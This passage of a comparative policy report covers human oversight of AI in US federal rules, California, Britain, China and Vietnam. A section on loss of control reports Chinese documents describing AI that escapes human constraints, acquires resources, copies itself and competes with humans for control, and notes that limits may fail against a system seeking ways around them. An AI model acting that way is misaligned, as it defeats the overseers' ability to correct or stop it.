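DHS missed the April deadline and published its update in July. By then it had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But it had also relabelled ICE's licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. However, it raised an airport screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired software that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond.

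A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. This is a much wider power than the officer has under OMB's memorandum, M-25-21. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or end date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to waivers of the minimum practices. But M-25-21 contains no comparable ban on surveillance, so only other laws would limit a waiver of the directive's ban.

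Human review can take a system out of the high-impact category. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, advised them in August 2026 that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. OPM reasons in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that an official who independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result has supplied the justification for the decision. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system.

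The argument is reasonable if officials really work this way, but once an agency decides that they do, it no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that might prove it wrong. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Bowman's colleague Quinn Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but warned that a tool can heavily influence a hiring decision without being subject to the safeguards. For example, a recruiter with three hundred AI summaries to read may never open the original applications.

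Agencies may also lack the staff for such reviews. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security manager at the Department of Agriculture, who wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. He would give them minimal privileges and monitor the networks continuously, which would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Rojas was discussing IT work, not benefit claims, but the same cuts could affect the people who review those claims.

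### Rules the executive can undo

One objection to all of these federal rules is that the executive can waive or withdraw them whenever it likes. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which contained over 100 requirements for agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. OMB then replaced the Biden-era memorandum with M-25-21. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the new memorandum kept many of the earlier safeguards, but OMB could have dropped them.

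Congress has limited this freedom somewhat. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance, and the Advancing American AI Act requires most agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out in early 2025 that agencies therefore still had to publish these inventories after Biden's order ended. But neither statute guarantees affected people a human review or an appeal, so a future memorandum could leave both out.

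GAO checks whether agencies comply with the law. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports GAO's finding that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required it to. The agency published its first in March 2026.

These checks can be narrow. GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, but according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the entries reveal little about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal standards. GAO cannot force an agency to do better. When it recommended in 2026 that OMB fill gaps in its AI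 guidance, GAO received no comments.

Inspectors general audit departments from the inside and report to both Congress and the department head. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* describes an audit in which the DHS inspector general told the privacy office to track required reviews and urged the civil rights office to finish its framework for AI risks. DHS dismissed most of the civil rights office's staff in March 2025. Inspectors general can only recommend changes, and their jobs are not secure. Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025, though not the one at DHS. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals broke the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

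Courts can do more for an affected person, because they can order an agency to change its practices. They apply the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, which no chief AI officer can waive. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that Idaho had violated disabled people's right to due process by using an unreliable formula to set their care budgets. The case concerned a state agency and a simple statistical tool, but due process also binds federal agencies. However, the ruling came four years after the lawsuit began, and people can only bring such a lawsuit if they know or suspect that software affected their case.

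Congress could resolve most of the objection by writing the minimum practices into law, but it has been slow to pass any law on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The objection is therefore largely right about fail-safes, human review and appeals, which depend on OMB. It is weaker for inventories, which rest on statute, and for due process, which rests on the Constitution.

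### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy agency regulates companies that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a loan, a home or a job. From January 2027 these companies must tell people about the technology and explain on request how they used it. In many cases they must also let people opt out.

The rules apply only where the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this depends on whether a human is involved, meaning that the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

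Suppose a property company in Fresno uses software to score rental applications. If an employee rejects everyone below 600 without opening their files, the company fails the test and must give applicants the notice, the explanation and possibly the opt-out. If she understands the score, reads the references and payslips, and can accept someone with 550, the company doesn't have to provide any of these, so applicants who get this fuller review may never learn that software scored them.

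The test requires more than a human clicking "approve", but it sets no minimum review time and does not cover whether the employee would be penalized for accepting too many applicants with low scores. The company itself first judges whether it meets the test. The privacy agency and the state's attorney general can investigate, but a rejected tenant cannot sue under these rules.

An earlier draft of California's regulations also covered technology that only helped people make decisions. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* criticises the narrower version because companies may claim human oversight that exists in name only. OPM's advice to federal agencies also gives them an incentive to make such claims.

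The federal government has also tried to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel any of them, because a president cannot do that without Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill released in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. No such law has passed, so California's rules stand.

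### Britain moves from restriction to permission

Until 2026, organisations in Britain could use software alone to make significant decisions only on the three grounds in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets them do so on almost any lawful ground, including their own legitimate interests, provided that they offer safeguards.

The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The old restriction still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

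The change would make little difference to someone like the nurse in Cologne, whose bank could already defend its automated refusal as necessary for the contract. It matters more where that defence is weak. For example, a letting agent in Leeds who wants software to reject prospective tenants no longer has to show that an employee could not have done the job. The agent must provide a human review on request, but many tenants will look for another flat instead of asking for one.

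A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). California's three conditions are more precise. British courts may take account of the EU's SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, so they could decide that a credit agency's score is not itself a decision even if lenders almost always act on it.

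The Act also lets ministers specify, by regulation, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could rule out token reviews, or declare that a brief check by a trained clerk is enough. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, which is a stronger check than the one on the chief AI officer at DHS. But Parliament cannot normally amend such regulations and very rarely rejects them.

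The police have more latitude and may take an automated decision without telling the person if, for instance, a warning would harm an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This rule has limited relevance to facial recognition because an officer normally decides whether to stop the person.

### Who would oversee the most capable models

The rules described so far concern decisions about individuals. Governments also worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A caseworker who can override individual decisions can do little about that, so the American proposals concentrate on the companies that develop "frontier" models, the most capable ones.

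*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors presented the original version in July as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

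The bills differ in how much power they would give the regulator. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for certain unintended actions of their models and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

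A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to a cabinet secretary, and through the secretary to the president, but a statute would at least give the courts something to enforce and Congress a specific official to question. The White House is currently acting without such a law. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) If the companies choose and pay these auditors, the auditors will need some protection against being replaced for an unwelcome report.

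British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek the Manchester Compact in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China and Russia belong to the G20, so countries with very different courts and legislatures would have to agree on what "human control" means. G20 agreements are political commitments that no court enforces.

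A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models but has no legal power to keep them off the market.

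## China's rules: user authority, company duties and party control

Chinese officials say that AI must be "safe and controllable". Like Burnham's call for humans to keep control of AI, this leaves open which humans should have control. China has no general AI law yet. A 2021 privacy law gives people some rights against automated decisions, regulations hold companies responsible for what their AI systems produce, and policy documents guide ministries and courts on newer products such as AI agents. The Communist Party leads the bodies that write, enforce and interpret these rules.

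### What "safe and controllable" means

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure". It can describe a self-driving car that avoids pedestrians or a chatbot that produces no banned political content. In the government's May 2026 policy on AI agents, which the newsletter Sinocism published in Chinese and English, "safe and controllable" means that safety, reliability and trustworthiness are "bottom-line requirements" from research to deployment. The stated aim is to prevent systemic risks.

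"Controllable" can also mean independent of other countries. Geopolitechs' translation and analysis of the policy, *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, finds a strong emphasis on technology that China controls itself, including domestic operating systems. Ownership also matters to the government, which blocked a foreign purchase of the agent company Manus about two weeks before it released the policy and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

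The user, the company and the party-state can each control an AI system in different ways. Suppose a phone assistant can order groceries on its own. The user controls it if she can see an order and cancel it. The company controls it if its engineers can cap its spending or switch it off. The party-state controls it if officials can decide whether the company may offer it, what it may say and which records the company must hand over.

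More control for the user, the company or officials can mean less for one of the others. If the company can change the assistant remotely, officials can order the company to change it, and the user may never find out. An assistant that ran entirely on the user's phone would be harder for officials to control, but also harder for the company to fix if it started buying the wrong things.

### Three classes of decision for AI agents

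China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the policy on agents with the state planning agency and the industry ministry on 8 May 2026. The policy, titled *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously.

The policy distinguishes decisions reserved to the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions that the agent may take by itself, but it does not specify which decisions belong in each class. For example, a travel-booking agent might compare train times by itself and ask before it buys a ticket, while the user decides whether to travel. Another company could let its agent buy the ticket without asking.

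The user is in the loop if the agent has to ask before each purchase, and on the loop if it buys by itself and she can cancel. Authorisation can blur this difference, because a user who ticks "allow payments up to 500 yuan" once has authorised hundreds of later payments that she will never look at individually. Asking her every time would keep her in the loop but could cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

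Users must keep the right to know about decisions that agents make on their own, and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over them. This rule is promising for an agent that drafts emails, since the user can read and delete the draft. It helps less with an agent that sends emails, unless the user learns of the message beforehand. The policy does not specify when the agent must inform the user. It does call for developers to provide tools that detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and traceable records in important uses.

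The Chinese policy covers far more everyday products than the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act, but the person overseeing the AI is often an untrained customer with other things to do.

Agents in "sensitive sectors and key industries" face stricter treatment. The CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to permit. They can require companies to file details of an agent with the authorities, have it tested and recall it if it proves unsafe. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mainly on companies' own assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The policy does not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, medicine, government approvals, courts and public security to face much stricter requirements than a general office assistant.

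The same policy encourages government bodies to use AI agents. It proposes agents that assist with administrative approvals, prepare court documents and recognise "abnormal behaviour" for public security. In these cases the agency is the user. If a police bureau's AI agent flags a man at a railway station, the bureau has the right to know and the final say, and the policy gives the man no comparable rights.

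### Guidance without an effective date

The agent policy contains no effective date and no penalties, and many of its items are requests for agencies to study, explore or encourage something. Its text does not support the description on some trade websites of the policy as binding from 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), carried on the Chinese government's English website, calls the document "implementation guidelines". Filing, testing and recalls have to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so an official needs a legal basis outside the policy to order a recall.

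The July date probably comes from separate rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. Five agencies issued those rules on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). The two documents are easy to confuse because both warn against emotional dependence and commentators often discuss them together. For example, Zhao's *China's new AI rules* presents them and new rules on ethics review as three developments of July 2026.

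The rules on human-like services bind companies. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide or self-harm. This is much more concrete human oversight than anything in the agent policy.

The agent policy may still affect what companies do. The three agencies have promised to monitor its implementation, and Chinese officials answer to their superiors for carrying out policy. A company that ignores the policy could find it harder to get the CAC's cooperation the next time it needs it. But a user whose agent overrides her wishes cannot sue simply because the company didn't follow the policy.

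### The right to refuse an automated decision

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is China's closest counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. It requires organisations to make automated decisions transparently and fairly, and bars them from using such decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Organisations that use automated decisions for marketing must also offer either a version that is not based on the person's characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

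If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to let the organisation decide solely by automated means. For example, if a bank in Nanjing uses software to reject a loan application, the applicant can ask why and insist that a person take part in the decision.

In the EU, the Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so the bank needs a permitted ground before it automates the decision. In China, the bank may automate first, and the applicant has to object. Many will not, either because they do not know that software made the decision or because they expect a clerk to give the same answer.

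Article 24 also does not specify what the clerk must do. Unlike the GDPR, it gives the applicant no express right to state their view or contest the decision, and it does not rule out a token review. It also leaves unclear whether a bank decides "solely" by automated means if an employee nearly always follows an outside company's score, which was the problem in the SCHUFA case.

If a company rejects someone's request, that person can go to court. When an organisation mishandles personal information and someone is harmed as a result, the organisation has to prove that it was not at fault. In most other disputes over AI, the injured person has to prove the company's fault, as the Supreme People's Court confirmed in September 2026.

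### What companies owe the regulator

Since August 2023, interim measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies have governed companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies are responsible for the content their systems generate. They must keep out illegal material, including content that incites people to overthrow the state, and uphold "core socialist values". If they find illegal content, they must stop generating and spreading it, retrain or otherwise improve the model, and report the matter to the authorities. They must also accept and handle user complaints.

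Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. Regulators can also ask the provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. These requirements give officials information about the system that users do not have.

Some of these duties serve both users and the state. Providers must respond to complaints, which helps a woman who finds a false story about herself in a chatbot's answers. But if a provider finds that a user is doing something illegal with the chatbot, it must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. Some peaceful political speech is illegal in China, so that duty can expose users to the police.

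The CAC writes and enforces many of these rules. It is a government agency and, under another name, the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in the July 2026 issue of its monthly digest, *人工智能月刊*, that the first stage of a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The CAC also announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed their filing.

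These numbers show that the CAC can act on a scale few regulators elsewhere attempt, but they are little help in judging whether it acted against the right products. The CAC's decisions are harder to review because it is both a government agency and a party body. A company can in principle challenge a government agency's penalty in court, but courts do not hear lawsuits against party bodies.

Ethics review adds a check inside the organisations that develop AI. Ten agencies issued rules on this review that took effect on 2 April 2026. Duan and colleagues say the rules turn abstract principles into procedures that companies can carry out and others can check. China's general 2023 rules on ethics review already required organisations that do sensitive AI research to set up a review committee. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk,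 must also have a second review by outside experts.

The committee can stop a bad design before it harms anyone, which a user with a "cancel" button cannot do. But the organisation that wants to launch the product usually appoints the committee, and the people the product will affect have no right to take part. The second review by outside experts reduces this problem for the riskiest projects.

### How courts assign liability

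On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes, with an explanation, in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The opinion's 24 articles cover subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, points out that the opinion is a policy document, not a law or a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, but it carries a lot of weight with the lower courts, whose judges have to apply older laws to these cases. The Court has separate rules on judges' own use of AI.

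Under the opinion, a company or user is normally liable only if at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. To judge fault, courts should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and what risks it posed. They should also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. If someone causes harm by using AI, the court should consider how far that user could have foreseen and controlled the harm.

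These factors make human oversight relevant to liability. A provider that lets an agent act with a lot of autonomy should have to take more precautions than one whose agent only makes suggestions. But the opinion does not assign weights to the factors, so two courts could disagree about whether the same confirmation screen was enough. Fang (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, supports the opinion but lists the unclear standard of fault among its weaknesses.

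Providers of generative AI are liable for content that defames someone or violates their privacy if they fail to act promptly after receiving a proper notice from the injured person, which must include initial evidence and the person's real identity. Anyone who deliberately prompts a chatbot to produce such content is also liable. If harm is imminent, a court can order the conduct to stop before it decides the case, as Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) explains.

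The rule is different for physical products such as self-driving cars. Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) that these come under product liability, where the main issue is whether the product was defective. Courts then consider, among other things, how far the user could control it. Generative AI mainly produces information, so it comes under the ordinary fault rule. An agent that moves money fits neither category well, since it can cause a direct loss but is not a physical product.

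Supporters of the opinion emphasise different aims. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the judicial committee, which approved the opinion, wanted judges to restrain developers' drive for profit and make providers take more responsibility for safety. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, puts more weight on innovation. In CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen says the main worry during drafting was that rules could hold back the industry. Shen welcomes the fault rule because companies that have done nothing wrong will not have to pay.

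A January 2026 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court gives an idea of what fault means in practice. A chatbot had given a user wrong information, promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and told the user to sue. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's agent, so the promise did not bind the company. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the court then considered whether the company had strictly reviewed illegal content, clearly warned users about the system's limits and taken practical steps to improve accuracy. The court found that the company had done enough and dismissed the claim.

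### A wrong payment and a stopped allowance

Suppose a shopkeeper in Chengdu tells an agent on her phone to pay a supplier 2,000 yuan, and the agent pays a different company with a similar name. She can first ask that company to return the money, which it has no legal ground to keep, and sue if it refuses. If the company has disappeared, she has to try to recover the money from the payment service or the agent's provider.

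China's E-Commerce Law gives customers of payment services fairly strong protection. The service must compensate for an unauthorised payment unless it proves that the customer was at fault. It must also correct mistaken payments, and is liable for the loss unless it proves that it did not cause the mistake. But in this case the payment service can reply that it followed the agent's instructions, and that the shopkeeper had given the agent access to her account.

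That leaves the agent's provider. The court would probably ask whether she had authorised payments without confirmation, whether the agent displayed the recipient's name and whether the provider could easily have made the agent check the account number against earlier payments. The Hangzhou ruling suggests that warnings and reasonable precautions can protect a provider, but it concerned wrong information, which a user can check before relying on it. A court could reasonably expect more from a provider whose product spends the user's money.

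The user's final say can also count against her. If the agent showed her the wrong name and she tapped "confirm" without reading it, the court may find her partly at fault and reduce her compensation. That may be fair if the warning was clear. But if the agent asks her to confirm forty things a day, she is more like the operators in Elish's "moral crumple zone", who take the blame for a system they could hardly supervise. The provider also holds the design documents and most of the logs that would show whether the warning was clear and how often she was asked to confirm.

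She can also complain to a regulator. If her bank supplied the agent, this would be the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance in June 2026, according to Merits & Tree's digest for that month. Complaining costs little money, but the regulator may correct the bank's practice without getting her money back.

Suppose a widower in a small town in Henan receives the minimum living allowance. The local office's software wrongly links him to a car owned by someone with the same name, and the office stops his payments. Official guidance encourages agencies to adopt AI for work like this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the guidance as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* and summarises it as encouraging faster paperwork and more effective surveillance. The guidance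 also urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors, so the local office may depend on software that it did not choose and cannot change.

The widower can ask for an explanation under Article 24, because the privacy law also applies to state agencies. He can then apply for administrative reconsideration, a free review that the county government would normally carry out in this case. If that fails, he can sue under the Administrative Litigation Law, which expressly covers disputes about the minimum living allowance.

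In court he has one clear advantage over the shopkeeper, because the agency must prove that its decision was lawful. If its only evidence is a database match and he can show that the car is not his, he should win. The court can cancel the decision and order the office to pay. State compensation is more limited and generally covers only direct property losses.

| | Wrong payment by a company's agent | Allowance stopped by an agency's system |
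|---|---|---|
| First step | Ask the recipient to return the money; complain to the provider | Ask for reasons; apply for reconsideration |
| Who has to prove the case | The user must usually prove that the provider was at fault | The agency must prove that its decision was lawful |
| What a court can order | Repayment or compensation | A new decision, payment of the allowance, limited compensation |
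| What is hard to reach | The provider's logs and design decisions | The wider system, party bodies and criminal investigations |

### The limits of suing an agency

Administrative lawsuits work best against a particular decision. The widower cannot ask a court to strike down a national regulation or the general policy of matching records. He can ask the court to examine a lower-level policy document that the office relied on, but only as part of his own case. If the court finds that document unlawful, it can refuse to apply the document and recommend that the agency change it.

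Courts do not accept these lawsuits against party organisations, acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, or investigative measures that the police take under the criminal procedure law. Someone who loses a benefit can therefore go to court more easily than someone whom the police single out through a system like the surveillance platform in Xinjiang.

China's courts also answer to the party. In its March 2026 work report, the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature that it upholds the party's "absolute leadership". Party officials do not necessarily decide every case about an allowance, and they have good reason to want local offices to follow the law. But if a judgment would reflect badly on an important local project, judges cannot rely on the independence from political leaders that outside accountability requires.

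Courts also work with the agencies they judge. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026) describes how a court in Yantai shares model cases with the market regulator. The regulator then checks its own practice, and the court makes further suggestions. Some cases concern heavy penalties on private businesses for minor infractions. This cooperation can help people who would never sue, because the regulator may stop making the same mistake.

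It can also make the court less neutral if a business later sues over a practice the court helped shape. The administrative law scholar Ma Chao, whose work the Monitor discusses, argues that the cooperation lacks comprehensive procedural rules and outside oversight. Ma links it to the performance targets that courts and regulators must meet, and proposes stronger supervision to protect the people affected.

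People who lose in court, or never get there, can petition higher authorities. The Supreme People's Court handles petitions about the courts' own work and sometimes resolves the underlying dispute. But petitioners cannot compel the authorities to act. The authorities may discipline the official responsible, sometimes through the party, without restoring the widower's allowance.

### Loss of control and the planned AI law

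Chinese officials also worry that AI systems could escape human control. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists "unauthorized actions" and "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks of agents, along with leaks of private data. Loss of control can range from an assistant that deletes the wrong files to systems that people can no longer correct or stop.

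The wider worry about losing control of AI appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of non-binding recommendations that Chinese experts prepare under the CAC's guidance. The first version, from 2024, mentioned a future in which AI acquires resources on its own, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A third version has since followed.

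Xi said at the World AI Conference in 2026 that the faster AI develops, the more promptly China must improve its measures to prevent loss of control. The Supreme People's Court quoted this passage when it presented its opinion on AI disputes, and the Monitor counts Xi's guidance among the political reasons for writing the opinion. But the opinion is about compensating people whom AI has harmed, and its rules would do little against a system that nobody can stop.

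In November 2026 an essay from the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

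Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider such scenarios overstated because the scenarios depend on an AI having unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they say, people can restrict an AI's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. This is a good argument for building such limits, but it depends on the limits holding against a system that may be looking for ways around them. If the *Qiushi* essay is right about current models, China cannot assume the limits will hold.

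The agent policy is closer to the sceptics' priorities. It mentions loss of control but mostly promotes the use of agents in factories, hospitals and government offices. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

A national AI law could turn some of this guidance into binding duties. PolicyCN reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation in its 2026 plan, and the state planning agency promised in July and again in November to speed it up. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, argues that the law should match both an AI system's abilities and how well it understands and judges to its task, rather than start from a list of dangers. It traces many of those dangers to a mismatch between what AI can do and how well it understands and judges. This approach would allow lighter rules for a translation tool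 than for an agent that approves loans, but legislators would still have to decide who may stop the agent and who can complain about it.

### Protection from companies and from the state

A common criticism of China's system is that it protects people from companies but not from the state. The penalties in the privacy law support this criticism. A company that seriously breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual turnover. If a state agency breaks it, a higher authority or the responsible regulator orders the agency to correct the problem, and the officials directly responsible may face discipline. The law also lets state agencies use people's data without telling them if telling them would obstruct the agency's work.

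The Supreme People's Court's opinion has the same imbalance, and it gives little help to a person who suspects that an agency's software misjudged them. It deals with disputes between private parties, some crimes and court procedure. Its opening cites the Civil Procedure Law, among others, but not the Administrative Litigation Law. The drafters consulted courts, government departments, companies and experts but, according to the Monitor, not the general public.

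The Chinese scholars who explain the opinion see it mainly as a response to a practical problem. Fang writes that people harmed by AI had often struggled to assert their rights because courts lacked clear rules. Sun says the opinion applies existing law to new situations, which gives companies predictable duties without creating a separate system for AI. On these accounts, it would be odd to criticise rules about deepfakes and faulty products for not restraining the police.

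This is a fair defence of the opinion, but not of the system as a whole. Ma's concern about neutral courts shows that scholars in China also see a problem on the state's side. But the criticism goes too far if it means that people have no protection from the state. A claimant who has lost an allowance through a false match can demand reasons, make the agency prove its case and win. He is far less likely to learn about, let alone stop, a system that the authorities use for national security or to watch for political dissent.

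## Oversight clauses in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Russia

Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general AI laws in late 2025, ahead of China, and Russia followed with a narrower law in July 2026. None of the three holds free national elections, so they are a good test of whether a government can adopt the EU's language on human oversight without the independent authorities and courts that enforce it in Europe.

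### Vietnam: oversight of "all decisions"

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's news portal, VGP, published a translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under Article 4, AI "shall not replace human authority and responsibility", and people must be able to oversee and intervene in all decisions and actions of AI systems.

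Article 7 prohibits obstructing, disabling or falsifying human oversight mechanisms. A manager who installs a script that clicks "approve" for a caseworker would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether he would break it by assigning her more cases than she has time to review properly.

Most of the concrete duties apply only to high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene, and the deployer must keep intervention possible during use. An implementing decree, in force since 1 May 2026, adds little. The relevant article, reproduced in Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, requires both parties to maintain ways for people to monitor the system and intervene, but it does not require the person monitoring to have any particular training, authority or time.

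Vietnam's prime minister listed the high-risk AI systems in Decision 33, which took effect on 15 August 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 of them, 31 in transport. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the high-risk duties apply only to listed systems, and many of these count as high-risk only if nobody meaningfully reviews their output.

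Credit-scoring software, for instance, is on the list if it decides on loans without independent approval by a credit officer. A bank in Da Nang can take its software off the list by having an officer approve each loan. This may well help applicants. But, as with the US Office of Personnel Management's advice on hiring tools, the bank then avoids the checks that might show whether the officer ever disagrees with the software. In the EU, credit scoring can be high-risk even if an officer approves every loan.

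An earlier, much broader draft of the list included systems for managing workers, safeguarding social order and helping officials make administrative decisions, according to LuatVietnam's *AI applications with great social impacts to face stricter oversight*. The final list has no such general categories. It includes software that suspends benefits on suspicion of fraud, but only in ethnic and religious affairs. A family that loses support under an ethnic minority programme therefore has more protection on paper than a pensioner who loses an ordinary allowance.

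The pensioner can still rely on Article 27, which covers all public services. Officials remain responsible for reviewing AI results and for the decisions they make using them. An agency must also publish an impact assessment for any system with a significant effect on human rights, social equality or the public interest, though it can leave out state secrets.

Vietnam's Artificial Intelligence Law exempts AI used solely for national defence, security and cipher work. The EU has a similar exemption, but Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security runs both the ordinary police and state security, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which purpose a police system serves. Even where the law applies, party, political, defence and security agencies do not have to publish information about systems they use internally, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence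 Law in Vietnam*.

Vietnam's law gives affected people a general public description of how a high-risk system works and what its risks are. If the system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must normally pay compensation and can then try to recover the money from the provider. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which has no compensation rule. But the Vietnamese law gives people no right to an explanation of their own case or to a human review.

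Vietnam's AI law does not give people a clear right to refuse automated processing. Bach (2026) writes in *AI and the right to choose* that if a traffic camera penalty rests mainly on an algorithm's identification, the driver can do little except accept it. Vietnam's general laws do let drivers file complaints and sue over penalties, but the AI law does not entitle them to learn how the camera identified their car.

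### Kazakhstan: a category for systems nobody can correct

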